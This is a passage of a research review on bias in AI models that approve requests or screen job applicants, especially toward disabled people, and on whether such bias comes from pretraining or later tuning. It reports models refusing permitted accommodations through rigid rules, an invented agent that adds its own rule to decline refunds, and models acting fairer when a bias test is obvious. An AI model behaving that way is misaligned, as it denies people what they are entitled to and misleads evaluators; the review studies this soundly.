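AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had five models play a professor receiving emails from researchers who wanted a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. In a pilot with one request at a time, every model approved every request, wherever the sender came from. No rule forbade sharing, so the models could still be strict about stated rules, but the result rules out a general reluctance to grant requests.

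To reveal the models' preferences, the researchers then made them choose between two requesters of equal academic rank, one from the Global North and one from the Global South. The Global South is a loose term for mostly poorer countries, but it includes some rich ones, such as Qatar and Singapore. The researchers ran about 307,000 such comparisons and also estimated what each model would do if the two requesters' countries had the same average income.

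| Model | Chose the requester from the Global South | Estimate for countries with equal income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11–13% |

The three large models therefore favored requesters from poorer countries, and most of that preference disappeared when incomes were equal. Their stated reasons included scarce resources and barriers to access. Claude refused to choose 3.3% of the time, typically on the grounds that choosing by nationality would be discriminatory. The two small models favored the Global North, citing strong academic traditions and better research facilities. AlDahoul and colleagues do not attribute this contrast to any one cause, because the large and small models differ in size, training data and tuning.

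Like the forced choices between job candidates, these percentages show the direction of a preference better than its strength. When a request included a sign of need and no rule barred it, the large models tended to favor the person who seemed to need more.

The reason for the need also affects the outcome. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, each in five versions. In one set, the writer has fallen behind on rent after losing the use of a car. The first version doesn't say what happened to the car. In the others, the cause is an accident, a repair the writer put off, a drunk-driving crash, or the same crash followed by counseling.

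In one task the models divided $10,000 among several people, so an even share in a group of five was $2,000. People whose trouble had an outside cause received $469 more on average than those who had caused it through an ordinary mistake. People who had made an ordinary mistake received $691 more than those whose trouble had a stigmatized cause such as drinking. People who took steps to recover received $795 more than people with the same cause who did not. These amounts depend on the instructions. In a subset of the tests, telling the models to consider who was "most deserving of support" raised the typical bonus for recovery from $100 to $467.

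Lukk did not test disability or compare the models with human participants, although the pattern matches what surveys find about public attitudes to welfare. The results are relevant to accommodations because approvers may consider whether a person is to blame for the condition behind a request. Alcoholism can count as a disability under the ADA, and a person who requests time off for treatment has to disclose a condition that these models associated with fault. Someone with a back injury from a car accident might get a more favorable response to the same request, in which case the approvers would not be uniformly strict, as they were in the exceptions experiment.

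*FairFund-Bench* also tested whether models behave better when a test for bias is obvious. Names signaled the writers' race and gender. In the transparent version, a model received several appeals that were identical except for the names. In the disguised version, each person had a different story, and the names rotated among the stories from one batch of appeals to the next. Overall, every racial group appeared with every story equally often, so differences between the stories averaged out.

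The typical model divided the money evenly every time when the appeals were transparent, but when they were disguised it did so in only 2% of the groups that varied race and 28% of those that varied gender. The average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women from $25 to $102. Models rarely split the money evenly when the appeals differed only in the cause of the need, even though that comparison was just as obvious.

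The models may have recognized a test, or the appeals may have resembled bias tests in their training. The models may also have been right to treat identical needs alike, as Lukk points out. Some of the increase may also be noise, because the averages ignore which group the models favored, so random variation pushes them above zero, and the amounts varied far more in the disguised version. Even so, if a researcher gave an approver two identical requests, one from a disabled person and one from a nondisabled person, an even split would be weak evidence of fair treatment in ordinary use.

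### The case for strictness

Strict approvers are appealing partly because they treat like cases alike. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while professional judges in the same experiment showed the opposite pattern. Changing the prompt did not make the model behave more like the judges.

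This could be an advantage for people whom officials tend to dislike or disbelieve. Much of the discrimination against disabled job applicants also occurs where people have discretion. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models came fairly close to people's judgments of what is reasonable but varied much less from one answer to the next. A worker's chances would then depend less on which official handled the request.

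Posner is not convinced this is enough. In a 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students apply the law in the same rigid way and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Not every model is consistent, either. In the academic requests, Llama typically chose the requester from the Global South about 5% of the time when that person's email came second and 52% when it came first. An applicant could reasonably object to a decision that depended on the order of the emails.

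Strictness also protects against manipulation. If an approver believes every hard-luck story, it rewards people who lie well or keep pushing, and those who ask once and accept the answer lose out. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents against customers who change tactics during a conversation, one agent keeps rejecting unsupported claims that somebody has already approved a store credit. It refuses an exception whatever the amount, but offers a permitted alternative. Anthropic, whose staff had talked its AI shopkeeper out of tungsten, concluded that making the shopkeeper follow procedures was among the most effective changes.

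DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strict adherence to rules may be better when an exception could have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. A bank that waives its credit score limit for one applicant may have to explain why it didn't do so for the next, whereas an approver that never makes exceptions at least applies the same rule to everyone.

### When a rule requires the exception

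For disability, legal risk is often a reason to grant an accommodation, because refusing one can itself break the law, as it can for American employers under the ADA. In Britain, disabled students have a right to reasonable adjustments under the Equality Act 2010, and a professor's ban on extensions does not override it. Disabled students make up more than 20% of the country's home students, according to *Stakeholder Perspectives on Whether and How Social Robots Can Support Mediation* (2025).

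An approver that strictly followed all the applicable rules would therefore have to grant many accommodations. A model that has only the local rule in its instructions may wrongly refuse them. Suppose a student with epilepsy has a seizure on the day a paper is due. If the prompt contains "no extensions or exceptions" and doesn't mention disability law, the model may refuse an extension because refusing seems the careful choice. Adding the legal duty to the prompt could correct this. That would be easy to test, but the exceptions experiment didn't include such a condition.

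Even with a complete set of rules, a strict AI approver would have to use judgment. Laws on accommodation use words such as "reasonable" and "undue," which don't set a numerical threshold the way a $150 income limit does. A model also has to choose how to read a rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested five models on 56 rules and found that whether they read a rule broadly or narrowly depended on both the model and the rule.

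The concern about manipulation is harder to dismiss, because an approver needs some way to check claims. It can ask for the documentation the law allows without refusing the accommodation. However, procedural rules can also become obstacles. *Accessibility, Safety, and Accommodation Burden in U.S. Higher Education Syllabi* (2025) found that American colleges tell students to present an official letter in advance and often describe accommodations as "not retroactive." A human instructor might accept a letter that arrives two days late because the student was in the hospital, but a model that enforced the syllabus literally would not. Software that checks paperwork, which the Labor Department has proposed for its own staff, could create the same problem.

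### Equal refusal rates and unequal burdens

An approver can refuse disabled and nondisabled people at the same rate and still do more harm to disabled people, because they need exceptions more often. In a survey of health system employees by Rodgers and colleagues, about 23% of the disabled employees had asked for a change at work because of a health condition or disability (a third of the 70% who had asked for any change), compared with about 4.5% of the others (8% of the 56% who had asked for any change).

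Suppose an AI approver handled one such health-related request from each of these people and refused 90% of the requests. It would refuse about 21 of every 100 disabled employees and 4 of every 100 others. If it refused only 25%, the numbers would be about 6 and 1. Disabled employees would be roughly five times as likely to be refused in both cases, but the stricter approver would widen the gap from about 5 people in every 100 to 17.

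The approver would make the same decision if the person had no disability, so there is no status effect, and asking would not lower anyone's score on anything else, so there is no request effect. Removing all mention of disability from the requests would not help and could make matters worse by hiding the reason the law requires an exception. The same refusal can also harm one person more than another. A worker who wants to start half an hour later to avoid traffic can accept a refusal, but a worker whose medication causes severe drowsiness in the morning may lose the job.

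A strict approver could end up penalizing people for asking if it began to count their requests. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful habits that agents pick up from their own records, includes an invented case in which an agent reads a forum post claiming that customers who return more than 15% of their purchases are always trying to cheat. The agent then adopts a rule to automatically decline these customers' requests for refunds without returning the goods. A similar rule for extensions would most harm students with chronic illnesses, who may have to ask several times a year, because each request would make the next one more likely to fail.

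## The view that the penalty comes from pretraining

Both the lower scores for disabled candidates and the strict refusals of exceptions could come from pretraining, before anyone tuned the model to be an assistant. According to this view, human writing contains a lot of prejudice against disabled people and suspicion of anyone who asks for special treatment. A model learns these attitudes in pretraining, and later tuning only brings them out in its answers.

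*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) describes a consensus among researchers that training on huge amounts of text has given models harmful social biases along with their abilities. *How far can bias go?* (2024) examined an entire pretraining dataset and found that the model's behavior amplified imbalances in the data. Kamruzzaman and Kim's hiring tests also fit this view. All five models they tested preferred the candidate without a disability, and the five companies that made them probably trained on much of the same public text. But those companies also use similar tuning methods, so the models' agreement doesn't show where the preference came from.

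### Latent and observed bias

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, distinguish two meanings of "bias". A *latent bias* is a pattern that a model acquired in pretraining and that may not yet be visible in its answers. An *observed bias* is a measurable difference in the answers.

Suppose the pretraining text included thousands of complaints about students who invent reasons for extensions. A researcher gives the base model an essay with an extension request attached and asks for a mark. The model may write another essay instead of giving a mark, so the researcher observes no penalty. After tuning, the model does return a mark, which may be lower because of those complaints.

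This makes the pretraining view harder to refute, because a base model that shows no penalty could still have a latent one. The same team's earlier paper, *Instructed to Bias* (2023), found stronger biases in tuned models but left open whether they came from pretraining, tuning or both. To find out, the researchers needed to vary the base model and the tuning data separately.

### The cross-tuning experiment

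Itzhak and colleagues used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which have 7 billion and 11 billion adjustable numbers. The original developers had tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model on each dataset separately, giving four combinations. They call this method cross-tuning.

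They tuned each combination three times with different *random seeds*, which fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. This produced 12 tuned models.

The researchers then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, systematic departures from logical reasoning that psychologists have found in people. Each test compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt and an altered one, which contains something that might distort the answer. In the test for anchoring, the model plays a manager who decides what share of some testing equipment to use for a new procedure. The altered prompt first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. If the model chooses 50% after the neutral prompt and 60% after the altered one, its score is (60 − 50) / 60, or about 0.17. Scores run from −1 to 1, and are positive if the model shifted the way people typically do and negative if it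 shifted the other way.

Chance strongly affected some scores. Three copies of OLMo tuned on the same Tulu-2 data with different random seeds scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 for negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news too much weight. Averaging over seeds helped, and the averages for models tuned on their original data correlated with the scores of the developers' own versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. But a researcher who tuned a model only once and found a penalty for requests could easily attribute it to the data when the seed had caused it.

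### Do the models group by base model or by tuning data?

Itzhak and colleagues compared whole patterns of bias by treating each model's 32 scores as a *vector*, a list of numbers that defines a point in 32-dimensional space. Models with similar biases lie close together. If biases come from the base model, the OLMo models should lie near one another and apart from the T5 models, whatever data they were tuned on. If they come from the tuning data, the models tuned on Flan should lie together.

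The silhouette score is one measure of this. For each model, let *a* be its average distance to the other models in its group and *b* its average distance to the models in the other group. The model's silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, and the score for a grouping is the average over all models. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means the grouping has almost no relation to where the models lie.

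| How the models were grouped | OLMo and T5, 32 scores per model | OLMo and T5, 6,000 scores per model | Llama 2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By an algorithm that ignores the labels | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

The 6,000 scores cover 30 of the biases, with one score per bias in each of 200 scenarios. In both versions, grouping by base model worked better than grouping by tuning data, and at least as well as an algorithm that could choose any two groups. When the researchers shuffled the labels 100 times, the shuffled groupings rarely did as well as grouping by base model.

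All these scores are close to zero, though. With 32 scores per model, two models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and two with different bases were only about 12% farther apart, at 1.33. The base model therefore mattered more than the choice between Tulu-2 and Flan, but most of the variation between models came from neither. Tuning data also had a small but statistically significant effect in the more detailed comparison.

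OLMo and T5 differ in size and internal design as well as in pretraining text, so the grouping can't show that the text was responsible. The check on Llama 2 and Mistral partly addresses this, because those two models are the same size and have similar designs. Itzhak and colleagues took six versions that other groups had already tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and the six again grouped by base model. This supports the main result but isn't strong evidence by itself. There are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so a perfect split by base model would occur by chance one time in ten.

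### A bias that went in opposite directions

Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo and T5 because their original tuning had changed some biases in opposite directions. One was *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is logically valid, but many people reject it because its conclusion is false. The "belief valid" score measures this tendency on valid arguments.

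Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, neither clearly different from zero. After the developers' original tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Anyone who compared only each base model with its tuned version would conclude that tuning had created both effects. The cross-tuned models give a different picture:

| Average "belief valid" score over three seeds | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
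|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Switching the base model changed the score by about 0.3, and switching the data changed it by no more than 0.03. OLMo's score fell after training on Flan, but it should have risen too if Flan had contained the bias.

The size of the effect depended much more on how the tuning was done. T5 scored 0.50 in the version its developers tuned, but only 0.10 when Itzhak and colleagues tuned it on Flan themselves. To save computing power, they used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. For a job applicant, a penalty five times as large could matter a great deal, even if its direction was set in pretraining.

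The certainty effect, a preference for sure gains over better gambles, was the other bias chosen for its opposite directions, and its results were less clear. T5 averaged 0.12 on Flan and 0.07 on Tulu-2, while OLMo averaged −0.07 on Flan and zero on Tulu-2, with individual seeds ranging from −0.15 to 0.16.

### Can a base model that scores zero be biased?

Itzhak and colleagues attribute the near-zero starting scores to latent bias, a tendency they say pretraining leaves in the model and tuning turns into visible behavior. They argue that tuning mostly draws on what is already there, citing the LIMA experiment, in which tuning on just 1,000 good examples brought out strong abilities.

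The zeros also have a simpler explanation. The base versions of OLMo and T5 can't reliably answer multiple-choice questions, so they won't show a consistent bias on a multiple-choice test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 28.6% and 23.0%, while guessing among four options gives 25%.

But Itzhak and colleagues assumed latent bias in their causal model and inferred it from how the tuned models grouped, without measuring it directly. Another explanation is that the two base models contained no such bias but responded differently to the same tuning data. For example, one base model might learn strict rule-following from a few examples of firm customer service, while the other needed many more. Strictness would then vary with the base model in a cross-tuning experiment, even though neither model had learned from its pretraining text to distrust people who ask for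 exceptions.

Two studies from 2026 looked inside models for a related bias, the tendency to drop a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In July, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that four of five base models switched to the hinted answer at most 4% as often as their tuned versions. They also found only a weak trace of the bias in the base models' internal activity, and concluded that tuning largely shapes the bias.

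In October, Gupta, Zhang and Jin's *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found a problem with comparisons of this kind. Most base models answer few questions correctly when the prompt is formatted as a chat, so they have few correct answers to abandon. With plain-text prompts, base models often gave in to misleading hints, and tuning made them give in less in four of six model families. The researchers then tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no misleading hints. In chat format, the resulting model gave in at least as often as one tuned on 939,000 examples.

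The October results are good evidence that a bias can be absent from a base model's chat answers and still be present in the model. Researchers can check that the base model is able to do the task before treating a zero as a lack of bias. The July prompts were identical for base and tuned models, so the same mismatch may have weakened the internal trace too. However, giving in to a user's hint is very different from marking someone down for a disability.

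A latent bias planted in pretraining may also not be permanent. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) traced the internal connections behind models' favoritism toward "us" over "them." After further training on Shakespeare, 92% of the most important connections for favoring one's own group were the same as before in GPT-2 Small, a very small early model, but only 2% were the same in Llama 2. The behavior could persist through other connections, but it would then be hard to say that the later model was expressing the same stored bias.

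### Experiments that change the pretraining text

The most direct test would be to pretrain the same model on different texts, tune both versions the same way, and compare them. Itzhak and colleagues call this "costly and unrealistic." *Rewriting History* (2025) offers a general method for altering pretraining documents and retraining, and uses it to study how models learn facts. Others have used very small models to reduce the computation needed.

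In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small models on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. They measured how often the models preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. About 3.4% of the training sentences were toxic or hateful, and removing them significantly reduced the models' bias. Removing the same number of harmless sentences had a smaller effect, so the improvement didn't come only from having less text. Having another model rewrite the toxic sentences in milder language helped surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting introduced that model's biases.

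Bias depended on the gender balance of the data as well as its hostility. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word also reduced bias, while adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicates reduced it much less. The researchers repeated the gender experiment with four seeds and got consistent results.

This is causal evidence that pretraining text affects social bias, but the models tested were built to fill in missing words, had no later tuning, and made no decisions about people. An equivalent experiment on disability would be fairly cheap. Researchers could add copies of sentences about disabled workers to the pretraining text with the mention of disability removed, or remove hostile remarks about people who ask for extra time.

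In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) tested whether the way a text expresses a generalization affects what a model learns. They trained a model with 68 million parameters on simple stories about invented groups, including the "valins," who were poor. Some versions just repeated that claim. Others described individual valins, mentioned exceptions, or gave circumstances that explained why a particular valin was or wasn't poor. Repetition made the model worse at adjusting to context, and a mixture of all these forms made it better.

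If the same happens in large models, how prejudice is worded in the training text could matter as much as how often it appears. A model that had mostly seen the unqualified claim that students who ask for extensions are lazy might apply it even to a student who had a seizure on the day of the deadline, while a model that had also seen many explained exceptions might not. Mun and colleagues found a similar harm from repetition in existing models of up to 32 billion parameters, but the result is a correlation, and the stereotypes they took from human surveys concerned nationality and gender, not disability.

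None of these small models went through post-training, which other experiments suggest can erase the effects of altering training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) removed discussions of AI from pretraining data to see whether models would behave better. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on about 3,000 invented documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. This advantage disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the evidence on whether such effects last is mixed.

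These results suggest that not everything a model learns from documents survives later training. They are weaker evidence about prejudice, which appears in many forms throughout pretraining. A few thousand similar documents added near the end are probably much easier to override.

### How much of this applies to requests

The cross-tuning experiment did not test any penalty for requests, and most of its 32 biases are errors of reasoning rather than unfair treatment. The closest to such a penalty is stereotyping, which measures whether information about a person's group changes the model's judgment. The four combinations had average stereotyping scores of 0.00, 0.02, −0.06 and −0.01, all smaller in magnitude than the researchers' threshold of 0.088 for a bias, so the experiment could not show whether stereotyping comes from pretraining or fine-tuning.

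Gamboa and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 8B may learn and process prejudice about disability differently from other social biases. They located the units inside three tuned models that contributed most to biased answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of these units were in the last layers, but those linked to disability were more concentrated in early ones. Results about gender or belief bias may therefore not hold for disability.

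The pretraining view also assumes that training text treats people who ask for accommodations with suspicion, but none of the experiments described here counted how often it does. If employers rarely write about their worries over cost, as Glazko and colleagues suggested, a model could learn open prejudice from pretraining but not those worries.

OLMo-7B and T5-11B are also small and old compared with the models employers can buy in late 2026. More importantly, Itzhak and colleagues swapped only instruction data, so their results can't rule out a large effect from preference tuning or reinforcement learning. One comparison of base and tuned models on hiring decisions, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, suggests that tuning is a source of the disability penalty.

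Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one model, Olmo 3 7B, through all of these stages. They studied harmless preferences, such as always naming the monarch when asked for a random butterfly. They called a preference deep if it persisted when they asked the same question in different everyday situations, and shallow if it did not.

| Stage of training | Questions with a deep preference | Questions with a shallow preference |
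|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After preference tuning and reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Pretraining accounted for most of the instruction-tuned model's deep preferences, which it held firmly across situations. Each later stage added shallow ones, which depended on the wording. Among the deepest preferences, 62.3% matched the base model's favorite answer, compared with 20.7% of the shallowest.

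If penalties for requests follow the same pattern, a penalty that appears however an applicant words a request for captions is more likely to come from pretraining, and one that depends on a particular phrase is more likely to come from later tuning.

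## The view that later tuning creates or enlarges the penalty

Post-training may increase a model's prejudice against disabled people, although people often assume it removes some of the prejudice the model picked up in pretraining. The main evidence comes from *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026), in which Wang, Shen and Thaler gave the same hiring test to base models and to the tuned models made from them. They use "alignment" to mean post-training.

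### Candidates with different qualifications

The audit covered nine base models and 20 tuned ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Llama, Qwen and Olmo. Wang and colleagues used public US labor data on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates with randomly drawn education, work experience, grades and skills. They wrote eight versions of each candidate's résumé, one for every combination of gender (male or female), race (white or Black) and disability status (reports a disability or reports none). Each model then chose between two different candidates, presented in random order, 400 times per occupation, or 70,800 times in total.

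The two candidates differed in qualifications, unlike those in Kamruzzaman and Kim's forced choices, so the researchers could compare the weight a model gave to a disability with the weight it gave to, say, a year of education. They estimated these weights with a logistic regression. For candidates i and j:

log [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = β₁Δfemale + β₂ΔBlack + β₃Δdisabled + δΔqualifications + λΔposition

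Each Δ is candidate i's value minus candidate j's. Δdisabled is 1 if only i reports a disability, −1 if only j does, and 0 if both or neither do. "Qualifications" stands for five terms (education, work experience, grades, average skill level and technology skills), each with its own weight. If the candidates differ only in that i reports a disability, everything on the right except β₃ drops out, so β₃ is the logarithm of the discrimination ratio.

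Across the 20 tuned models, β₃ was −0.066, which means the models chose disabled candidates 6% less often than equally qualified rivals (e^−0.066 is about 0.94). In a contest between two otherwise equal candidates, the disabled candidate had a 48.3% chance of being chosen. Women had a 13% advantage over otherwise identical men, and Black candidates had an 8% advantage over white ones.

The disability penalty looks larger when compared with education than with work experience. A year of education had a weight of 0.122, so reporting a disability counted against a candidate about as much as having six and a half fewer months of education. A year of work experience had a weight of 0.522, so the same penalty was equal to less than seven weeks of it.

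The effect of disability varied across models, and some favored disabled candidates. Olmo 3 7B showed the largest effect, but leaving it out did not change the overall pattern. The estimate also varied with the statistical method. Two methods that allow the effects to combine in more complicated ways gave penalties of about 5% and 9.5%.

Some disabled candidates faced a larger penalty than average. When neither candidate had any work experience, the tuned models chose the disabled one about 11% less often. Disabled people are less likely to have an unbroken work history, so this affects many real applicants. The penalty was also larger in occupations with a larger share of disabled workers, ranging from about 4% where that share was smallest to about 9% where it was largest.

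Human employers give disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses, according to the meta-analysis that Wang and colleagues used as a benchmark. The models' penalty was about a ninth of that on a logarithmic scale. The gap is so wide that the models probably discriminated less, but the two figures measure somewhat different things. An employer can ignore every applicant, while the models had to pick one of two. Experiments on employers also usually name a condition, such as a spinal cord injury, whereas these résumés said only that the candidate reported a disability.

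The audit measured the effect of disability status, not of asking for accommodations, because none of the candidates asked for anything and the résumés didn't indicate what a disabled candidate might need. The candidates compared with the disabled ones explicitly reported having no disability, so part of the 6% difference could be a reward for that statement.

### The same models before and after tuning

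To find out what tuning changed, the researchers compared ten matched pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. The two models in a pair share their design and, with minor exceptions, their pretraining, so differences in their choices should come from post-training.

| Detail of the candidate | Weight in base models | Weight in tuned models | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 times |
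| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 times |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 times |
| Education, per year | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 times |
| Work experience, per year | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 times |
| Average skill level | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 times |
| Grades | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 times |
| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 times |

The disability penalty was 0.053 larger after tuning, an increase of 152%. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold. None of the three effects changed direction. The base models already chose disabled candidates about 3% less often, a statistically significant difference, so tuning did not create the whole penalty.

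This is compatible with the cross-tuning experiment and with the idea that pretraining leaves a slight latent bias that ordinary tuning makes more visible.

The tuned models in these pairs had a larger penalty (−0.087) than all 20 tuned models together (−0.066), so the tuned models outside the pairs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, must have had a smaller one on average. Employers are more likely to use those commercial models, but nobody outside the companies that make them can compare them with their base versions.

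### Did tuning add prejudice or attention?

The base models in the audit may have shown only a small disability penalty because they could not do the task. The regression's pseudo R-squared, which measures how well the candidates' details predict a model's choices, was about zero for the base models and 0.29 for the tuned ones. The base models behaved somewhat like a recruiter who chooses by coin toss, and so ignores both disability and qualifications.

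Randomness in a model's choices pulls every weight in a logistic regression toward zero. If the model's underlying weight on disability is b and the randomness in its choices is s, the regression estimates b/s. If tuning cut s to a quarter of its value and changed nothing else, the estimated disability penalty would quadruple, and so would the estimated weight on every qualification.

Dividing the disability weight by the weight on a qualification cancels s. In the base models, the disability penalty was equivalent to 0.0345/0.0214, or about 1.6 years of education. In the tuned models it was equivalent to 0.0871/0.0967, or 0.9 years, which is 56% as large. The same calculation gives 59% for work experience, 62% for average skill level, 72% for grades and 75% for technology skills. Wang and colleagues don't report these percentages, which are calculated here from the published weights. They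 are imprecise, especially the 56%, because the base models' weights on disability and education have large margins of error relative to their size.

The disability penalty therefore grew in absolute terms but shrank relative to the effect of qualifications. A disabled candidate's chance of being chosen over an equally qualified rival fell from 49.1% in the base models to 47.8% in the tuned ones. If the disabled candidate had one more year of experience than the rival, the chance rose from 51.5% to 57.7%.

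The log ratio compares how a disabled candidate and an equally qualified candidate fare, so it is the right scale for measuring whether, and how much, a screener discriminates. The comparison with qualifications shows how much better qualified a disabled candidate must be to do equally well. It is more useful for finding where the penalty comes from, because a general improvement at the task does not affect it. The comparison with qualifications gives no sign that tuning added prejudice against disabled candidates, and tuning may have removed some.

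The claim in the paper's title holds for gender and race on both scales. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew faster than the weight on any qualification, so better attention to résumés can't fully explain them.

This argument assumes that tuning reveals how a base model already weighs the information in résumés. A base model that barely uses the résumés may not weigh that information in any stable way, so base models that can already do the task would provide a better test.

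### Base models that could already judge applicants

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared base and tuned versions of ten newer models from companies such as Google, IBM, Nvidia and Alibaba. They tested for bias by age, race and gender but not disability. Each model chose between two short applicant profiles for a vacancy, and the graduation year indicated age. The software allowed only the two applicants' names as answers, so even the base models almost always gave a valid answer.

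Post-training lowered older applicants' chance of selection by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and the age penalty grew in eight of the ten model families. When the models instead rated applicants one at a time from 1 to 10, post-training still shifted the ratings against older applicants, but by only 0.075 points.

Four of the base models already gave a lot of weight to how well an applicant's skills matched the vacancy. In those families, tuning increased the age penalty in GLM 4 (from about 6 points to 13) and Ernie 4.5 (from almost nothing to 2), but reduced it in Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5. Tuning increased the penalty in all six of the other families, whose base models gave skills less weight. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the growth came from models learning to read an application.

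GLM 4's result is harder to explain that way, because its age penalty roughly doubled while its weight on skills rose by only about a third. Tuning can evidently make a capable model more biased, though it did not do so consistently.

Tuning also made the models' choices more alike. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants by this measure and the tuned models excluded 17.3%, mainly because the tuned models judged qualifications similarly. With the tuned models, the rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. If tuned models share a disability penalty, applying to a different employer may not help much.

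### The tuning data and the models' internal activity

To find out why tuning helps women and Black candidates more than disabled ones, Wang and colleagues studied the instruction data for Olmo 3, all of which its developers published. They used a language model to classify the 110,295 examples, out of about 2.15 million, that concern safety. Disability came up in 4.6% of these, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider among examples about how people perceive or treat a group, where disability appeared 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. Among examples that advocate equal standing for the group, it appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

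Tuning may improve a model's treatment of disabled people less when the examples contain fewer arguments for treating them as equals, but the evidence is a correlation among three groups in one dataset. The researchers counted only the safety examples, about 5% of the total, and did not test whether adding examples about disability and retraining the model would shrink the penalty. Gender, race and disability also differ in many other ways, including how people write about them in the pretraining data.

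*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), a second audit of the same data, shows that such counts can be misleading. The researchers had Olmo 3 7B write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the workers' gender. After instruction tuning, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times as high as before. Yet words for women were only 7.7% more common in the data than words for men. Most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men, so someone who had only the occupation counts would have predicted a shift toward men.

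Wang and colleagues also gave Olmo 3 32B pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the first candidate reported a disability. At each layer, they measured how far this change pushed the model's internal activity toward choosing that candidate. They averaged the result over 1,770 pairs, then subtracted the base model's figure from the tuned model's.

At the final layer, tuning shifted the effect of being Black by +0.440, of being female by +0.267 and of being disabled by −0.083. But averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was slightly positive (+0.049), though smaller than for gender (+0.094) or race (+0.184). The evidence from inside the model that tuning made it less favorable to disabled candidates therefore comes from the later layers.

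These measurements don't establish a cause either. Activity at the final layer is only one step from the answer, so it will nearly always match the model's choices, whatever caused them. A stronger test would alter the internal signal for disability and check whether the penalty disappeared. The shifts also have the same scale problem as the regression weights, because a tuned model that responds more to everything in a résumé will tend to show larger shifts.

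### Cues that should not affect the answer

If tuning makes models respond more to everything in a prompt, a request could affect the decision just by being there. The July 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues is relevant, although it tested models on multiple-choice questions and not on decisions about people. The researchers added one of seven misleading cues to questions, such as a user's remark that the answer was probably C, an irrelevant fact, a set of wrongly answered examples, or a fake earlier reply in which the model had chosen the wrong option. They counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the one the cue suggested.

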